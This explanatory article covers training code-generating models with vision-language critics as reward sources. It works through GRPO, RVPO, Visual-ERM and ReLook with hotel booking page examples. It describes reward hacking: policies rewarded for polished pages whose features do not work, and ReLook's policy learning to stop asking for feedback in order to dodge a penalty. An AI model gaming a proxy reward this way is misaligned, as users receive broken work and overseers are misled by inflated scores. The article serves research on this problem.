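# Vision-language critics as rewards for training code generators, and how models exploit them

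## Code that must be judged on screen, and how reinforcement learning uses a reward

Language models that write code usually learn from automatic checks on the code itself, such as whether it compiles and passes its tests. These checks work poorly for web pages, browser games, charts, slides and vector drawings, because much of what people want from such work can be judged only by running the code and looking at the result. Since 2025, several research groups have used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, as a *visual critic*. The critic receives a screenshot and returns a score, a comparison or written advice. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then uses the score to improve the model that wrote the code.

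Take a hotel's booking page. The code loads without an error. But a large photograph of the lobby overlaps the form and covers the "Book" button, and the date field, complete with label and calendar icon, does nothing when a visitor clicks it, because the script never attached any behaviour to it. The usual checks differ in what they would find:

| Check | Button under the photograph | Dead date field |
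|---|---|---|
| Compiler or build step | missed | missed |
| Unit test in a simulated browser | missed | found, if somebody wrote a test for it |
| Screenshot | found | missed |
| Click in a real browser | found | found, if something checks what changed afterwards |

A compiler reports code that breaks the rules of the language, so it misses both faults, which are in legal code. A unit test runs one piece of the program and checks for a stated result. Unit tests for web code often run in a simulated browser such as jsdom, which can execute a page's scripts but doesn't lay out or render the page. Elements never overlap there, so a test that triggers the "Book" button passes.

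A click in a real browser is a stricter test. Playwright is a tool that drives browsers from a script, and the *Auto-waiting* page of its manual lists the conditions that must hold before it clicks. One is that no other element would receive the click at that point, so if the photograph stays over the button, the click ends in a timeout error. Playwright's *Actions* describes how a script can skip this check by sending the click event straight to the button, but the test then passes on a page where nobody with a mouse could book a room. The click on the date field succeeds, so the test finds that fault only if it then looks for a calendar. If the photograph were transparent, the screenshot would look fine but the click would still fail.

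One could write careful tests for this one page, but training requires judging many thousands of pages, each with its own layout and names for things. Some of what people want, such as a pleasant layout, has no test. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why unit tests do not carry over from single functions to whole websites. It adds that visual inspection alone is not enough either, since a page can look perfect even when its event handlers are broken.

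### Rendering and the proxy reward

Rendering turns code into pixels. For the multi-page sites of Jiang and colleagues, this means installing the packages the project depends on, bundling the files, starting a local server, and opening the pages in a browser that runs without a window. This produces screenshots and a log of errors. A page in a single HTML file needs only the browser.

The *policy* is the code-generating model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any revisions. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and training changes the policy's weights to make highly rewarded rollouts more likely.

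Imitation would be a simpler way to train, but it has a weakness for visual code. *IR4RL* (2026), which studies programs that redraw a given image, points out that a model trained to match reference code may be penalized for drawing the right picture with different code. A reward computed from the rendering avoids this, because any code with the right result scores well. For this task, the reward is the similarity between the rendered output and the target image.

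The hotel asked for its booking page in a sentence, so there is no target image to compare the page with, and the reward has to come from something else. *WebRenderBench* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of reward for web interface code, based on visual similarity, on code quality and function (correct syntax, passing tests), and on human or AI feedback about matters such as readability and taste. A visual critic provides the third kind, although it may also be instructed to judge whether the page seems to work.

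Whatever its source, the number is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between them as the true reward minus the proxy. Suppose a critic that sees only a screenshot gives 0.9 to a booking page whose date field doesn't work, while a traveller who needs a room would give it 0.1. The gap is −0.8. The paper calls a proxy misspecified if it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. It defines reward exploitation, or reward hacking, as training that raises the proxy without a matching rise in real quality. The emphasis on ranking suits the training method used in most of this work, which relies entirely on comparison.

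### GRPO on a group of four pages

The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It first samples several rollouts for the same task. If the policy writes the booking page four times, for example, the rewards might be 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, here 0.3, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.22, to get each rollout's *advantage*.

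| Page | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, well laid out | 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B: works, plain | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C: polished, dead date field | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D: produces no screenshot | 0 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Every token (a word or fragment of code) in a page then receives that page's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in A, raises it about a third as strongly for those in B, and lowers it for those in C and D. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the sampling, such as 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

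The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that this network is usually about as large as the policy itself, and that GRPO avoids it by using the group's average instead. However, GRPO needs more samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that it often runs with far more samples per prompt, since an advantage has meaning only relative to the other answers to that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

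If a lenient critic adds 0.2 to the reward of all four pages, the advantages do not change. If all four pages get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens early in training, when a weak policy produces no page that renders. An error does harm when it changes one page's score relative to the others. Suppose the critic overrates page C because it looks polished, and gives it 0.7 instead of 0.2. The mean rises to 0.425. Page C now has the largest advantage in the group, +1.03, page A drops to +0.65, and page B, which works, falls slightly below zero. This one mistaken score makes the policy more likely to write dead date fields and less likely to write plain pages that take bookings.

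GRPO has no built-in defence against this. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee this in complex tasks. It reports that even a carefully annotated set of mathematical solutions contains about 20% wrong labels.

The method also gives all of a page's code the same credit, regardless of which part earned the reward. If page A contains a useless function, that function's tokens get the same +1.34 as the code that makes the booking. *IR4RL* describes rollouts in which early operations improve the drawing and later ones spoil it, yet all share one advantage. It therefore adds rewards from intermediate renders. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to reproduce charts, also argues that a single reward at the end is too sparse for a rollout with several rounds of revision.

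The last part of the objective is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training keeps a frozen reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before training, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. When the two agree, r is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the estimate is about 0.19, and if it gives ten times the probability, about 1.40. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the estimate by 0.04, so the penalties in these two cases are about 0.008 and 0.056.

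These amounts are small next to an advantage of 1.34. The penalty slows the policy's drift, but a reward that pushes the same way in group after group can still move it far. The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of the drift, so a policy that learns to write working calendars may receive the same penalty as one that learns to write calendars that look good but don't work.

### Feedback from another model

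Researchers used one model's judgement to train another before visual critics existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chat assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People supplied only about ten written principles for judging harm, though the training still used human labels for helpfulness. In the first phase, a model answered a prompt, criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward, a method they called "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. Visual critics extend this idea from text to rendered output and share its known weakness, that the judging model's blind spots carry over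 into the reward.

### Three uses of a critic

*Constitutional AI* already distinguished between critiquing a response to guide a rewrite and comparing responses to produce a reward. Work on visual code adds a third use, evaluation. The three are easy to confuse because the same model can do them all with nearly the same prompt.

During training, a critic scores rollouts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy's weights. A critic can also advise on a revision by writing something like "the photograph covers the Book button". The code model then edits the page, which doesn't require changing any weights. When a critic evaluates a finished model, its scores go into a table of results.

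Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, used a critic that looked at rendered pages and returned structured feedback for the next revision. They then fine-tuned the code model to see whether it could learn to do without the critic. Fine-tuning recovered 25% of the gain achieved by the best version with a critic in the loop, so most of the benefit was lost without the critic's advice.

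All three uses appear in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Its critic judges a record of a GUI agent at work. A GUI agent is a model that operates a page by clicking, typing and pressing keys.

- For evaluation, they measured how often a judge picked the website that a human voter had preferred. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement rose from 65.6% with code alone to 69.1% with the record of interaction added. With GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge they found no significant difference.
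- For advice, a coding agent repaired 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts, against 55.4% when its feedback came from the code alone.
- For training, a reward model that read only the interaction records cut build failures by 7.2 percentage points compared with a reward model that read only code. The quality of the websites was comparable.

The same kind of evidence greatly improves repairs but only modestly improves agreement with voters, so a gain in one use may not carry over to another.

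The harm from a critic's mistake also depends on how the critic is used. Bad advice spoils one page, and the next screenshot may reveal the mistake. A mistake in a training reward recurs over thousands of rollouts, and the policy learns to produce whatever triggered it. A mistake in evaluation doesn't change the model, but it misleads readers of the results. This is most likely when the same model supplied the reward, because a policy that has learned to score well with that model will do so again in evaluation. For this reason, *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different model for the final evaluation from the critic that scored pages and advised on revisions during training.

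### Why most of the evidence comes from the web

*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (2026) lists earlier work that used rendered output as a training signal for charts, web interfaces, slides and vector graphics. Games are another case, and perhaps the hardest, since a game has to keep working over minutes of play. Chi and colleagues mention games that compile but freeze when the scene changes, and games whose figures move out of step with their animation. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses small browser games as its main training material because the short click-and-type tests common for web pages exposed too little.

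Charts and vector graphics often come with a target image, and the task is to write code that reproduces it. A similarity measure can then supply the reward without a critic. According to *ViCo*, a system named VinciCoder compares images using the numerical features that a vision model extracts from them. Requests for websites seldom come with a target image, so a critic is more useful there.

Web pages are also convenient to study because a browser is free, runs unattended, and can accept clicks as well as take screenshots. The games in these studies are web pages too. Human judgements of websites are easier to get, and Chi and colleagues could draw on 6,858 pairs of sites that users of a public comparison service had voted on. There is less evidence about slides and vector drawings, and results from web pages may not hold for static drawings, which have no interactive parts to test.

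## How a visual critic turns a rendered page into a reward

To compute the reward, a program runs the code in a browser, takes one or more screenshots and sends them to the critic with written instructions. It then reads a score from the critic's answer and rescales it for training. Each step can lose information about the page, and the critic can't judge what an earlier step left out.

### From code to screenshots

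The browser usually runs in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine and often from the internet, because nobody has checked the generated code. Without internet access, if the hotel's booking page loads a photograph or a font from another site, the screenshot will show a gap or a substitute.

A *render gate* then gives zero reward to code that produces no valid screenshot. In *WebVibe* (2026), which trains a model to generate interactive websites, code passes the gate only if it is not cut off, the page starts without errors in React (a common library for building interfaces), and something is visible. Visual judgement is expensive, so a gate also saves money. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang and colleagues call the critic only for sites that have passed the structural checks.

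Next, the program captures part or all of the page. If the browser window is 800 pixels high and the booking page is 3,200, a screenshot of the window shows only the top quarter. The cancellation terms further down could be unreadable without affecting the score. A full-page screenshot includes them, but the program may have to shrink it to fit the critic's input limit. At a quarter of the original size, 16-pixel text is 4 pixels high. Splitting the page into several images keeps the detail but takes more compute.

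A still image also doesn't show motion, so a slideshow of hotel rooms that jams on its first picture looks the same as one that works. Taking several frames helps with slow changes, but one frame per second will usually miss a ball that passes through a paddle in a tenth of a second.

Other faults lie in states that appear only after someone acts, such as an open calendar, a menu or an error message. *WebVibe* deals with some of these by running a script that tries to bring the page into a list of reference states. The reward is

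R = g × (0.5F + 0.5V)

where g is 1 if the page passes the render gate and 0 otherwise, F is the share of functional checks passed, and V is the average visual similarity over the reference states, as judged by a vision-language model. A state that the script can't reach counts as zero.

Suppose the booking page has three reference states (as loaded, with the calendar open, and after a booking) and two checks, one for the date field and one for the "Book" button. If the date field doesn't work, the page passes one of the two checks and never shows the calendar. If the similarity is 0.9 in the other two states, V is 0.6 and the reward is 0.55. A critic that received only the first screenshot would have given 0.9. But the method covers only the listed states, so it misses faults anywhere else.

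### From screenshots to a number

The prompt sets the criteria for the critic's score. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn a screenshot of an interface into code. One of its prompts requests a similarity score from 0 to 100 based on layout, colour, typography, spacing and fine detail. Another roughly weights similar criteria, from 30% for layout down to 10% for details like button corners, and instructs the critic to ignore differences in the content of photos and icons. This is sensible when the code generator has no access to the original photographs, but it means that a picture of the wrong hotel doesn't lower the score. Neither prompt includes whether anything on the page works as a criterion.

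The critic returns a score and a justification, but the training program uses only the score as the reward and discards the justification. The policy can therefore receive the same lower score whether the critic wrote "The photograph covers the Book button" or "the text is slightly too small". The first of these prompts also asks for the score before the justification, so unless the critic reasons beforehand, writing the justification can't make the score more accurate.

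Finally, the program rescales the score and often combines it with others. *WebGen-R1* takes a weighted sum of its critic's 0–5 score and two other terms. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds a 0–1 score for layout and visual polish to a GUI agent's success rate, a small bonus for richer code, and a penalty term. The bonus is meant to discourage minimal pages that look acceptable but do nothing.

GRPO then normalises the total within each group of rollouts, which can magnify small differences. Four pages with scores of 81, 80, 80 and 79 receive advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do four pages with scores of 90, 50, 50 and 10. If the critic's scores vary by a point or two from one call to the next, the advantages in the first group are mostly noise.

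### Tasks with and without a target image

If the hotel supplies a finished design, the critic can compare the page with it and catch factual mistakes such as a wrong price or a missing room type. If the hotel supplies only a one-sentence request, two good pages may look very different. The critic then receives the screenshots and the request, as in *WebGen-R1*, and has to apply its own standard for a good booking page. It can't check the price unless the request states it.

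This difference limits the choice of reward. Visual rewards come in four kinds:

| Kind of reward | Formula for page i | Use without a target image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity measure | similarity(target, page i) | no |
| Absolute score from a general model | score(page i) ÷ maximum score | yes |
| Comparison among candidates | number of other pages that page i beats | yes, if the critic judges against the request |
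| Reward model trained for the purpose | output of the trained model, for example 1 − (severity of errors ÷ largest severity in the batch) | depends on its training data |

### Fixed similarity measures

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenCoder*, built their reward from three measurements on matched blocks of the target and the rendered page:

- The block reward is the area of the matched blocks divided by the combined area of all blocks in both images.
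- The text reward is 2 × (shared text) ÷ (length of text 1 + length of text 2), known as the Sørensen–Dice similarity.
- The position reward is 1 − max(|x₁ − x₂|, |y₁ − y₂|), where the coordinates are the centres of two matched blocks as fractions of the page size.

The total is a weighted sum. Suppose the hotel's design has a button labelled "Book now", and the policy labels it "Book" and places it a tenth of the page too high. The text reward is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two labels, or 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 8) = 0.67. The position reward is 0.9. If the matched blocks cover three quarters of the combined area, the block reward is 0.75. With each weight set to one third, the total is 0.77.

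These measures take little compute and give the same result every time, but each covers only the properties in its formula. *ScreenCoder* also evaluates pages on colour, but its reward has no colour term, so wrong colours don't lower the reward as long as the blocks still match. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the position score of the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 0.693 to 0.825 and its block score from 0.707 to 0.733. The reported results don't separate the two stages, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

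Embedding similarity is less literal. A vision model turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers. The model might be CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, or DINO, which was trained on images alone. The reward is typically the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u·v ÷ (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way.

This weakness arises because these models learn during training to ignore small shifts and changes of scale. A photo of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves to the left, but moving a point in a chart changes the data. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, show a chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 to its target, even though its bubbles are misplaced and its colour bar and vertical axis are wrong. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP similarity as a training reward, the policy did worse on two benchmarks than it had before reinforcement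 learning.

Embedding scores can also be too strict. In *Code2World*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had their model draw a labelled box in place of each photograph on the original screen. They report that embedding models penalise this heavily, even when the layout is right.

### An absolute score from a general model

A general vision-language model can follow an instruction to ignore the labelled boxes. For a page with a target image, the simplest reward is score(target, page) ÷ 100. For an open-ended request, the request replaces the target.

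*Code2World* rewards a model with a weighted sum of two such scores. The model predicts the next screen of a phone app after a user's action and writes that screen as HTML. One score measures how well the predicted screen matches the real next screen. For the other, the judge is shown the old screen, the action and the predicted screen, and assesses whether the change makes sense.

| Training | Follows from the action | Elements match the target |
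|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 78.5 | 58.7 |
| Plus visual reward | 78.9 | 65.4 |
| Plus action reward | 88.2 | 60.1 |
| Plus both | 94.3 | 71.4 |

The visual reward alone improved the appearance of the screens and left their logic almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues suspect a degree of reward hacking, but the numbers also fit the simpler explanation that appearance improved because the reward measured it. A vision-language model also produced the evaluation scores in the table, so they aren't an independent check on the judge.

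Yang and colleagues object to absolute scores more generally, arguing that they are noisy, poorly calibrated, and sensitive to the prompt's wording and the choice of scale. Noise is variation between calls that has nothing to do with the page. A judge is well calibrated if a score of 80 always means the same quality.

GRPO cancels any error the critic makes equally on every page in a group, so the dangerous errors are those that differ between pages in the group.

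### A pair of pages that absolute scores rank wrongly

Suppose two versions of the booking page are both built from the hotel's design. A careful designer would give version A 78 out of 100 for similarity to it and version B 74, because B's form is slightly misaligned.

The critic scores each page in a separate call. Both pages use a substitute font, which the critic happens to penalize heavily in the first call and lightly in the second. It gives A 73 and B 77. In a group of these two pages, the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B, so training moves the policy towards B's misaligned form.

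Now the critic receives the design and both pages in one call. It penalizes the font as heavily as before, but this time on both pages. It gives A 73 and B 69, both five points too low, so A still ranks higher.

Suppose a critic's scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one page is truly 4 points better than the other. If the critic scores the pages in separate calls, it will rank them wrongly about 29% of the time. Scoring both in one call lowers this to about 8% if most of the error is severity that the critic applies to both pages, leaving a standard deviation of only 2 points specific to each page. If little of the error is shared, scoring them together helps much less.

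### Relative Visual Policy Optimization

Yang and colleagues based their training method, Relative Visual Policy Optimization (RVPO), on such comparisons. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model to draft a page from a screenshot and to *polish* the draft by comparing its rendering with the screenshot. The N in UI2Code^N is the number of polishing rounds.

For each target, the policy writes 16 candidate pages, and the program assigns rewards as follows:

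1. A page that fails to render gets −1.
2. When the task is polishing, the critic compares the new page and the previous draft with the target. If the new page is worse than the draft, it gets 0.
3. The remaining pages enter a tournament. The critic looks at the target and two candidates at a time and scores both. A page's reward is 1, plus 1 for every win and ½ for every tie.

A page that beats all 15 others gets 16, and one that loses every comparison gets 1. One wrong comparison changes a page's reward by at most a single point, so the tournament also averages out some of the critic's mistakes. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages in the usual way. Yang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, in order not to constrain the updates too much, so nothing in the objective holds the policy near its starting point. (An appendix to their paper describes simpler rewards, an absolute score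 for drafts and a yes-or-no reward for polishing, but the main text gives the tournament as the default.)

RVPO's critic, GLM-4.5V, agreed with people on only 62% of comparisons when used off the shelf, where guessing would give about 50%. Fine-tuning it on 8,500 examples labelled by Gemini-2.5-Pro, each with a target and two renderings, raised agreement to 94%. RVPO's critic is therefore partly a purpose-trained reward model as well.

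The test of the reward compared several training runs that started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in reward design. For polishing, an absolute score gave a limited improvement on synthetic pages and no consistent improvement on real ones, while RVPO did best on both. For drafting, an absolute score from a vision-language model helped moderately and RVPO helped more. These results support using comparisons instead of absolute scores, although some of RVPO's advantage may come from the critic's extra training.

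In the full training run, reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable drafts on Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real web pages, from 79.3% to 88.6%. A draft counted as acceptable if OpenAI's o4-mini gave it at least 80 out of 100. The gain was 6 to 10 points with each of four judges, including two that were not used in the reward. The polishing result, a rise from 76% to 80% on real pages, is weaker evidence because the judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had also labelled the critic's training data.

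### What comparison costs and what it cannot tell

Sixteen pages need 16 absolute scores but form 120 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Yang and colleagues report that comparing the pages still took little time. In one training iteration, writing the code took 130.9 seconds, rendering it took 38.8 and comparing the results took 3.9, or 2.2% of the total. The comparisons can run in parallel, so they may require a lot of computing despite the short elapsed time.

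A more basic limit is that a comparison doesn't measure whether either page is good. Suppose the policy writes four bad booking pages. From best to worst, they win three, two, one and zero comparisons, so their rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four excellent pages would get the same rewards and advantages. This is less of a problem in polishing, where each page must at least match the previous draft, but a first draft only has to render.

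A tournament also ignores how far apart the pages are in quality. If one page deserves 90 points and the other three deserve 30, 29 and 28, absolute scores give the 30-point page an advantage of −0.54, but a tournament gives it +0.45, so the policy learns to write more pages like it.

The rewards can't show whether training is working, either. In a tournament, every win is another page's loss, so if all 16 pages take part, the average reward is 8.5 at both the start and the end of training. Researchers need a separate evaluation to see progress, whereas they could at least track an absolute score during training.

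### A reward model trained to find differences

Liu and colleagues trained Visual-ERM, a critic that lists what is wrong with a picture. It covers three tasks, each with a target image: turning charts into plotting code, tables into Markdown (a simple text format), and vector drawings into SVG code. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters that was poor at spotting small differences.

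The training data consist of 104,000 pairs of chart images, 125,000 pairs of table images and 111,000 pairs of vector drawings. To produce some of the faulty images, stronger models inserted errors into correct code, which guarantees that the data include each main type of error. Other faulty images come from a weaker model's mistakes on the task, which are closer to what a policy will produce in training. GPT-5-mini then described the differences between the images in each pair, and automatic checks removed descriptions that did not fit the image or the correct code.

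For each new pair, Visual-ERM returns a list of errors. Every entry has a category, a description and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical), and entries for charts also state where the error is. The program adds up the severities and divides the sum by the largest sum in the batch. The reward is

r = (1 if the code renders, otherwise 0) + (1 − severity sum ÷ largest severity sum in the batch)

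Suppose the policy redraws a chart of the hotel's monthly bookings with a slightly wrong shade of blue (1), no label on the vertical axis (2) and a falling line where bookings rose (3). These error scores sum to 6. If the worst chart in the batch totals 12, the reward is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A drawback of simply adding the scores is that three slightly wrong colours lower the reward as much as one reversed trend.

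Liu and colleagues compared this reward with one based on DINO similarity. The scores are averages or totals of each benchmark's own measures, and higher is better:

| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Vector drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

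Visual-ERM did better in every row, but by very different margins. On charts with Qwen3-VL-8B, the DINO reward gained 6.5 points and Visual-ERM gained 8.4. On tables, the DINO reward made results much worse, probably because tables are mostly exact text, which DINO represents poorly. A text-based reward, which compares the structure of the generated table with the correct one, also left the average for tables below its starting point, at 74.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed visual feedback is necessary and sufficient for this kind of training. The table results support this, but the chart results show that a coarse reward can also work.

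A training step took less time with Visual-ERM (0.17 hours) than with the much smaller DINO model (0.24 hours). The DINO method was slower because it cuts each image into many pieces to preserve detail.

Visual-ERM still makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,335 image pairs with expert-checked lists of errors. Their F1 score combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports. Under strict matching, Visual-ERM scored 42.1 out of 100, against 5.3 for the model it started from and 29.5 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. A policy in training can therefore make many errors without losing reward.

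Visual-ERM outputs a list, which a model can also use to revise its code. On the chart task, an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 69.6 to 77.6 over three rounds of revision with these lists, almost as much as it gained from reinforcement learning. When it relied on its own criticism instead, its score fell to 65.7.

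## ReLook: a critic that scores pages and advises on revisions

Visual-ERM's developers tested its error lists as a reward and as advice, but separately. ReLook combines the two uses in one training run. A critic scores each version of a page and writes comments that the policy uses for the next version. Li and colleagues, at Tencent and several other institutions, released a preprint in October 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published a revised version in July 2026. The revised version adds experiments with other critics and a stricter test of the system's main rule for revisions.

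ReLook trains two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are small text models that can't process screenshots, so their only information about how a page looks comes from the critic's comments. The critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, is a vision-language model about ten times as large, and its weights stay frozen.

### One rollout from first draft to final page

The policy receives a request for a page and an instruction to ask for feedback unless its answer is flawless. A rollout then proceeds as follows:

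1. The policy writes a short plan and a complete page, and adds a marker if it is asking for feedback.
2. A program opens the page in a sandboxed browser and takes three full-page screenshots, one after loading, one a second later and one a second after that.
3. The critic receives the request, the code and the three screenshots. It returns a score and written advice.
4. The program adds the advice to the policy's context, and the policy writes a new version of the page.
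5. The cycle ends when the policy stops asking for feedback or reaches the limit of three rounds.

For the hotel's booking page, the critic might write that the lobby photograph covers the "Book" button. The policy can't see the photograph, but it can find and change the lines of code that position it.

Nobody clicks on anything, so the calendar stays closed in all three screenshots. The critic also reads the code, so it might still notice that the date field doesn't work because no script is attached. But reading the code may also lead the critic to give points to a page whose code looks correct even though it doesn't run.

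The sandbox replaces outside fonts and images with local files so that the same page always produces the same screenshots. Li and colleagues also describe a security setting that forbids inline scripts. Taken literally, this setting would disable all the JavaScript in a single-file HTML page, the format that several of their example requests ask for. They don't explain how the renderer handled such pages.

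### The reward

The reward for a rollout is

R = V × L

The critic scores each round from 0 to 1, and the visual score V is the average of these scores. L is 1 for rollouts shorter than 12,000 tokens, 0 for those longer than 14,000, and (14,000 − length) ÷ 2,000 in between.

If a rollout has a visual score of 0.6 and a length of 13,000 tokens, L is 0.5 and the reward is 0.3. A worse page with a score of 0.4 gets a higher reward if its rollout stays under 12,000 tokens.

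The length factor is meant to discourage repetition, but for long pages it also discourages good revisions, because every revision is a complete new page that uses up the allowance. Three versions of a 4,500-token page total 13,500 tokens before the plans and comments, so L is at most 0.25. With an average score of 0.8, that rollout gets a reward of at most 0.2. A policy that stopped after a first draft scoring 0.5 would get the full 0.5.

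The render gate applies if any of the three screenshots is invalid, for instance because the page crashed or timed out. It guards against a critic that overrates plausible code. *PrismaCoder* (2026), a system for charts, web pages and vector graphics, similarly gives zero to any answer that lacks valid code of the required type.

A gate can leave a weak policy with very few rewards to learn from, so the researchers also instructed the policy, in every prompt, to write code that a browser can run. During training, the share of outputs that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%. No experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the gate.

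### How averaging can favour the worse page

Because V is an average, the reward doesn't measure only the page that the user would receive. Two rollouts for the booking page might go like this:

| Rollout | Score in each round | Final page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The hotel would prefer the page from rollout A, but rollout B gets the higher reward. If the group contained only these two rollouts, GRPO would make everything in rollout A less likely, including its excellent final version.

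Li and colleagues chose the average to credit progress across rounds. It also rewards good first drafts, an advantage they don't mention, and first drafts matter more because they want the finished model to work without the critic. A reward based only on the final page would give full credit to a policy that always starts badly and relies on the critic to improve its pages.

### Learning from a text with two authors

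A finished rollout contains the policy's plans and pages with the critic's comments in between. If GRPO applied the advantage to every token, a successful rollout would also reinforce the comments, which the policy didn't write. The training program therefore *masks* the critic's tokens by setting their advantage to zero.

The researchers sampled eight rollouts per request and subtracted the group's mean score from each, as standard GRPO does. They then scaled the resulting advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group. This helps when scores are noisy. For example, if four pages score 81, 80, 80 and 79, their advantages stay small because scores within other groups vary much more.

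Masking stops the policy from learning to write advice through the reward, but a model that has to work without the critic needs some ability to criticise its own pages. An optional second term in the training objective, the *distillation loss*, supplies it. At each token of the critic's advice, the program compares the critic's probabilities for the next token with the policy's:

distillation loss = average over the advice tokens of KL(critic's probabilities ‖ policy's probabilities)

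KL is the same divergence as in the KL penalty. For example, after the words "the photograph", the critic might give "covers" a probability of 90% and the policy 30%. If all other words count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. Once the policy's probability reaches 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The default weight on this term is 0.1.

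The critic bases its comments on the screenshots, but the policy has only the text. The policy can learn from them which complaints usually follow a certain kind of code, such as a photograph with a fixed position above a form, but it can't learn to determine whether a particular photograph covers the button.

### A penalty that taught the policy not to ask

Li and colleagues found that a revision often scored lower than the version before it, even when the critic's suggestions were sound. They call this *behavioural collapse*. When they made the untrained Qwen model keep revising, its scores fell after two or three rounds.

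ReLook first tried to fix this by giving a rollout a negative reward if a revision scored lower than the previous version. The policy then requested feedback less often, which avoided the penalty but gave up the benefit of the advice, and performance suffered. In effect, training became ordinary reinforcement learning with a visual score.

To illustrate the incentive with made-up numbers, suppose a better revision adds 0.1 to the reward and a worse one subtracts 0.2. Asking for feedback then raises the expected reward only if revisions succeed more than two thirds of the time. A small model may fall well short of that. Learning to leave out the marker that requests feedback is easier than learning to revise reliably, because it changes only a single decision.

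The researchers call this reward hacking, and it fits the definition, since the policy raised its reward by avoiding penalties without improving its pages. This could happen even if the critic made no mistakes, because the fault lay in the rule that turned its scores into a reward. The researchers don't report the size of the penalty or how far the number of requests fell, so we know that the problem can occur but not how strong it was.

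### Forced Optimization

ReLook replaced the penalty with a rule called *Forced Optimization*. A revision enters the rollout only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the program discards it and the policy tries again, up to ten times in each round. If all ten attempts fail, the rollout ends and keeps its best version.

This removes the incentive that undermined the penalty. A score above all the earlier ones always raises the average, so asking for feedback can't lower V. A revision can now lower the reward only through the length factor. With the new rule, requests for feedback increased during training and settled at about two rounds per task. Li and colleagues suggest that most tasks have little left to improve after two refinements. The length factor could also explain why requests leveled off, as could the difficulty of beating the best score so far.

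The rule guarantees that the critic's scores go up, but the pages may not get better, because scores are noisy and the program scores each attempt only once. A short calculation, which is not in the ReLook paper, shows how much this matters.

Suppose every revision is exactly as good as the original page, so that their scores differ only through noise. Assume also that the noise is independent between calls and that ties never occur. The original and ten attempts give eleven scores, each equally likely to be the highest. The probability that at least one attempt outscores the original, and the program accepts a revision that is no better, is therefore 10/11, or about 91%. With only one attempt, it would be 50%.

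Under the same assumptions, a rollout has about a 70% chance of passing two rounds of revision in a row without any real progress. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, the first accepted revision will appear nearly 5 points better than the original on average.

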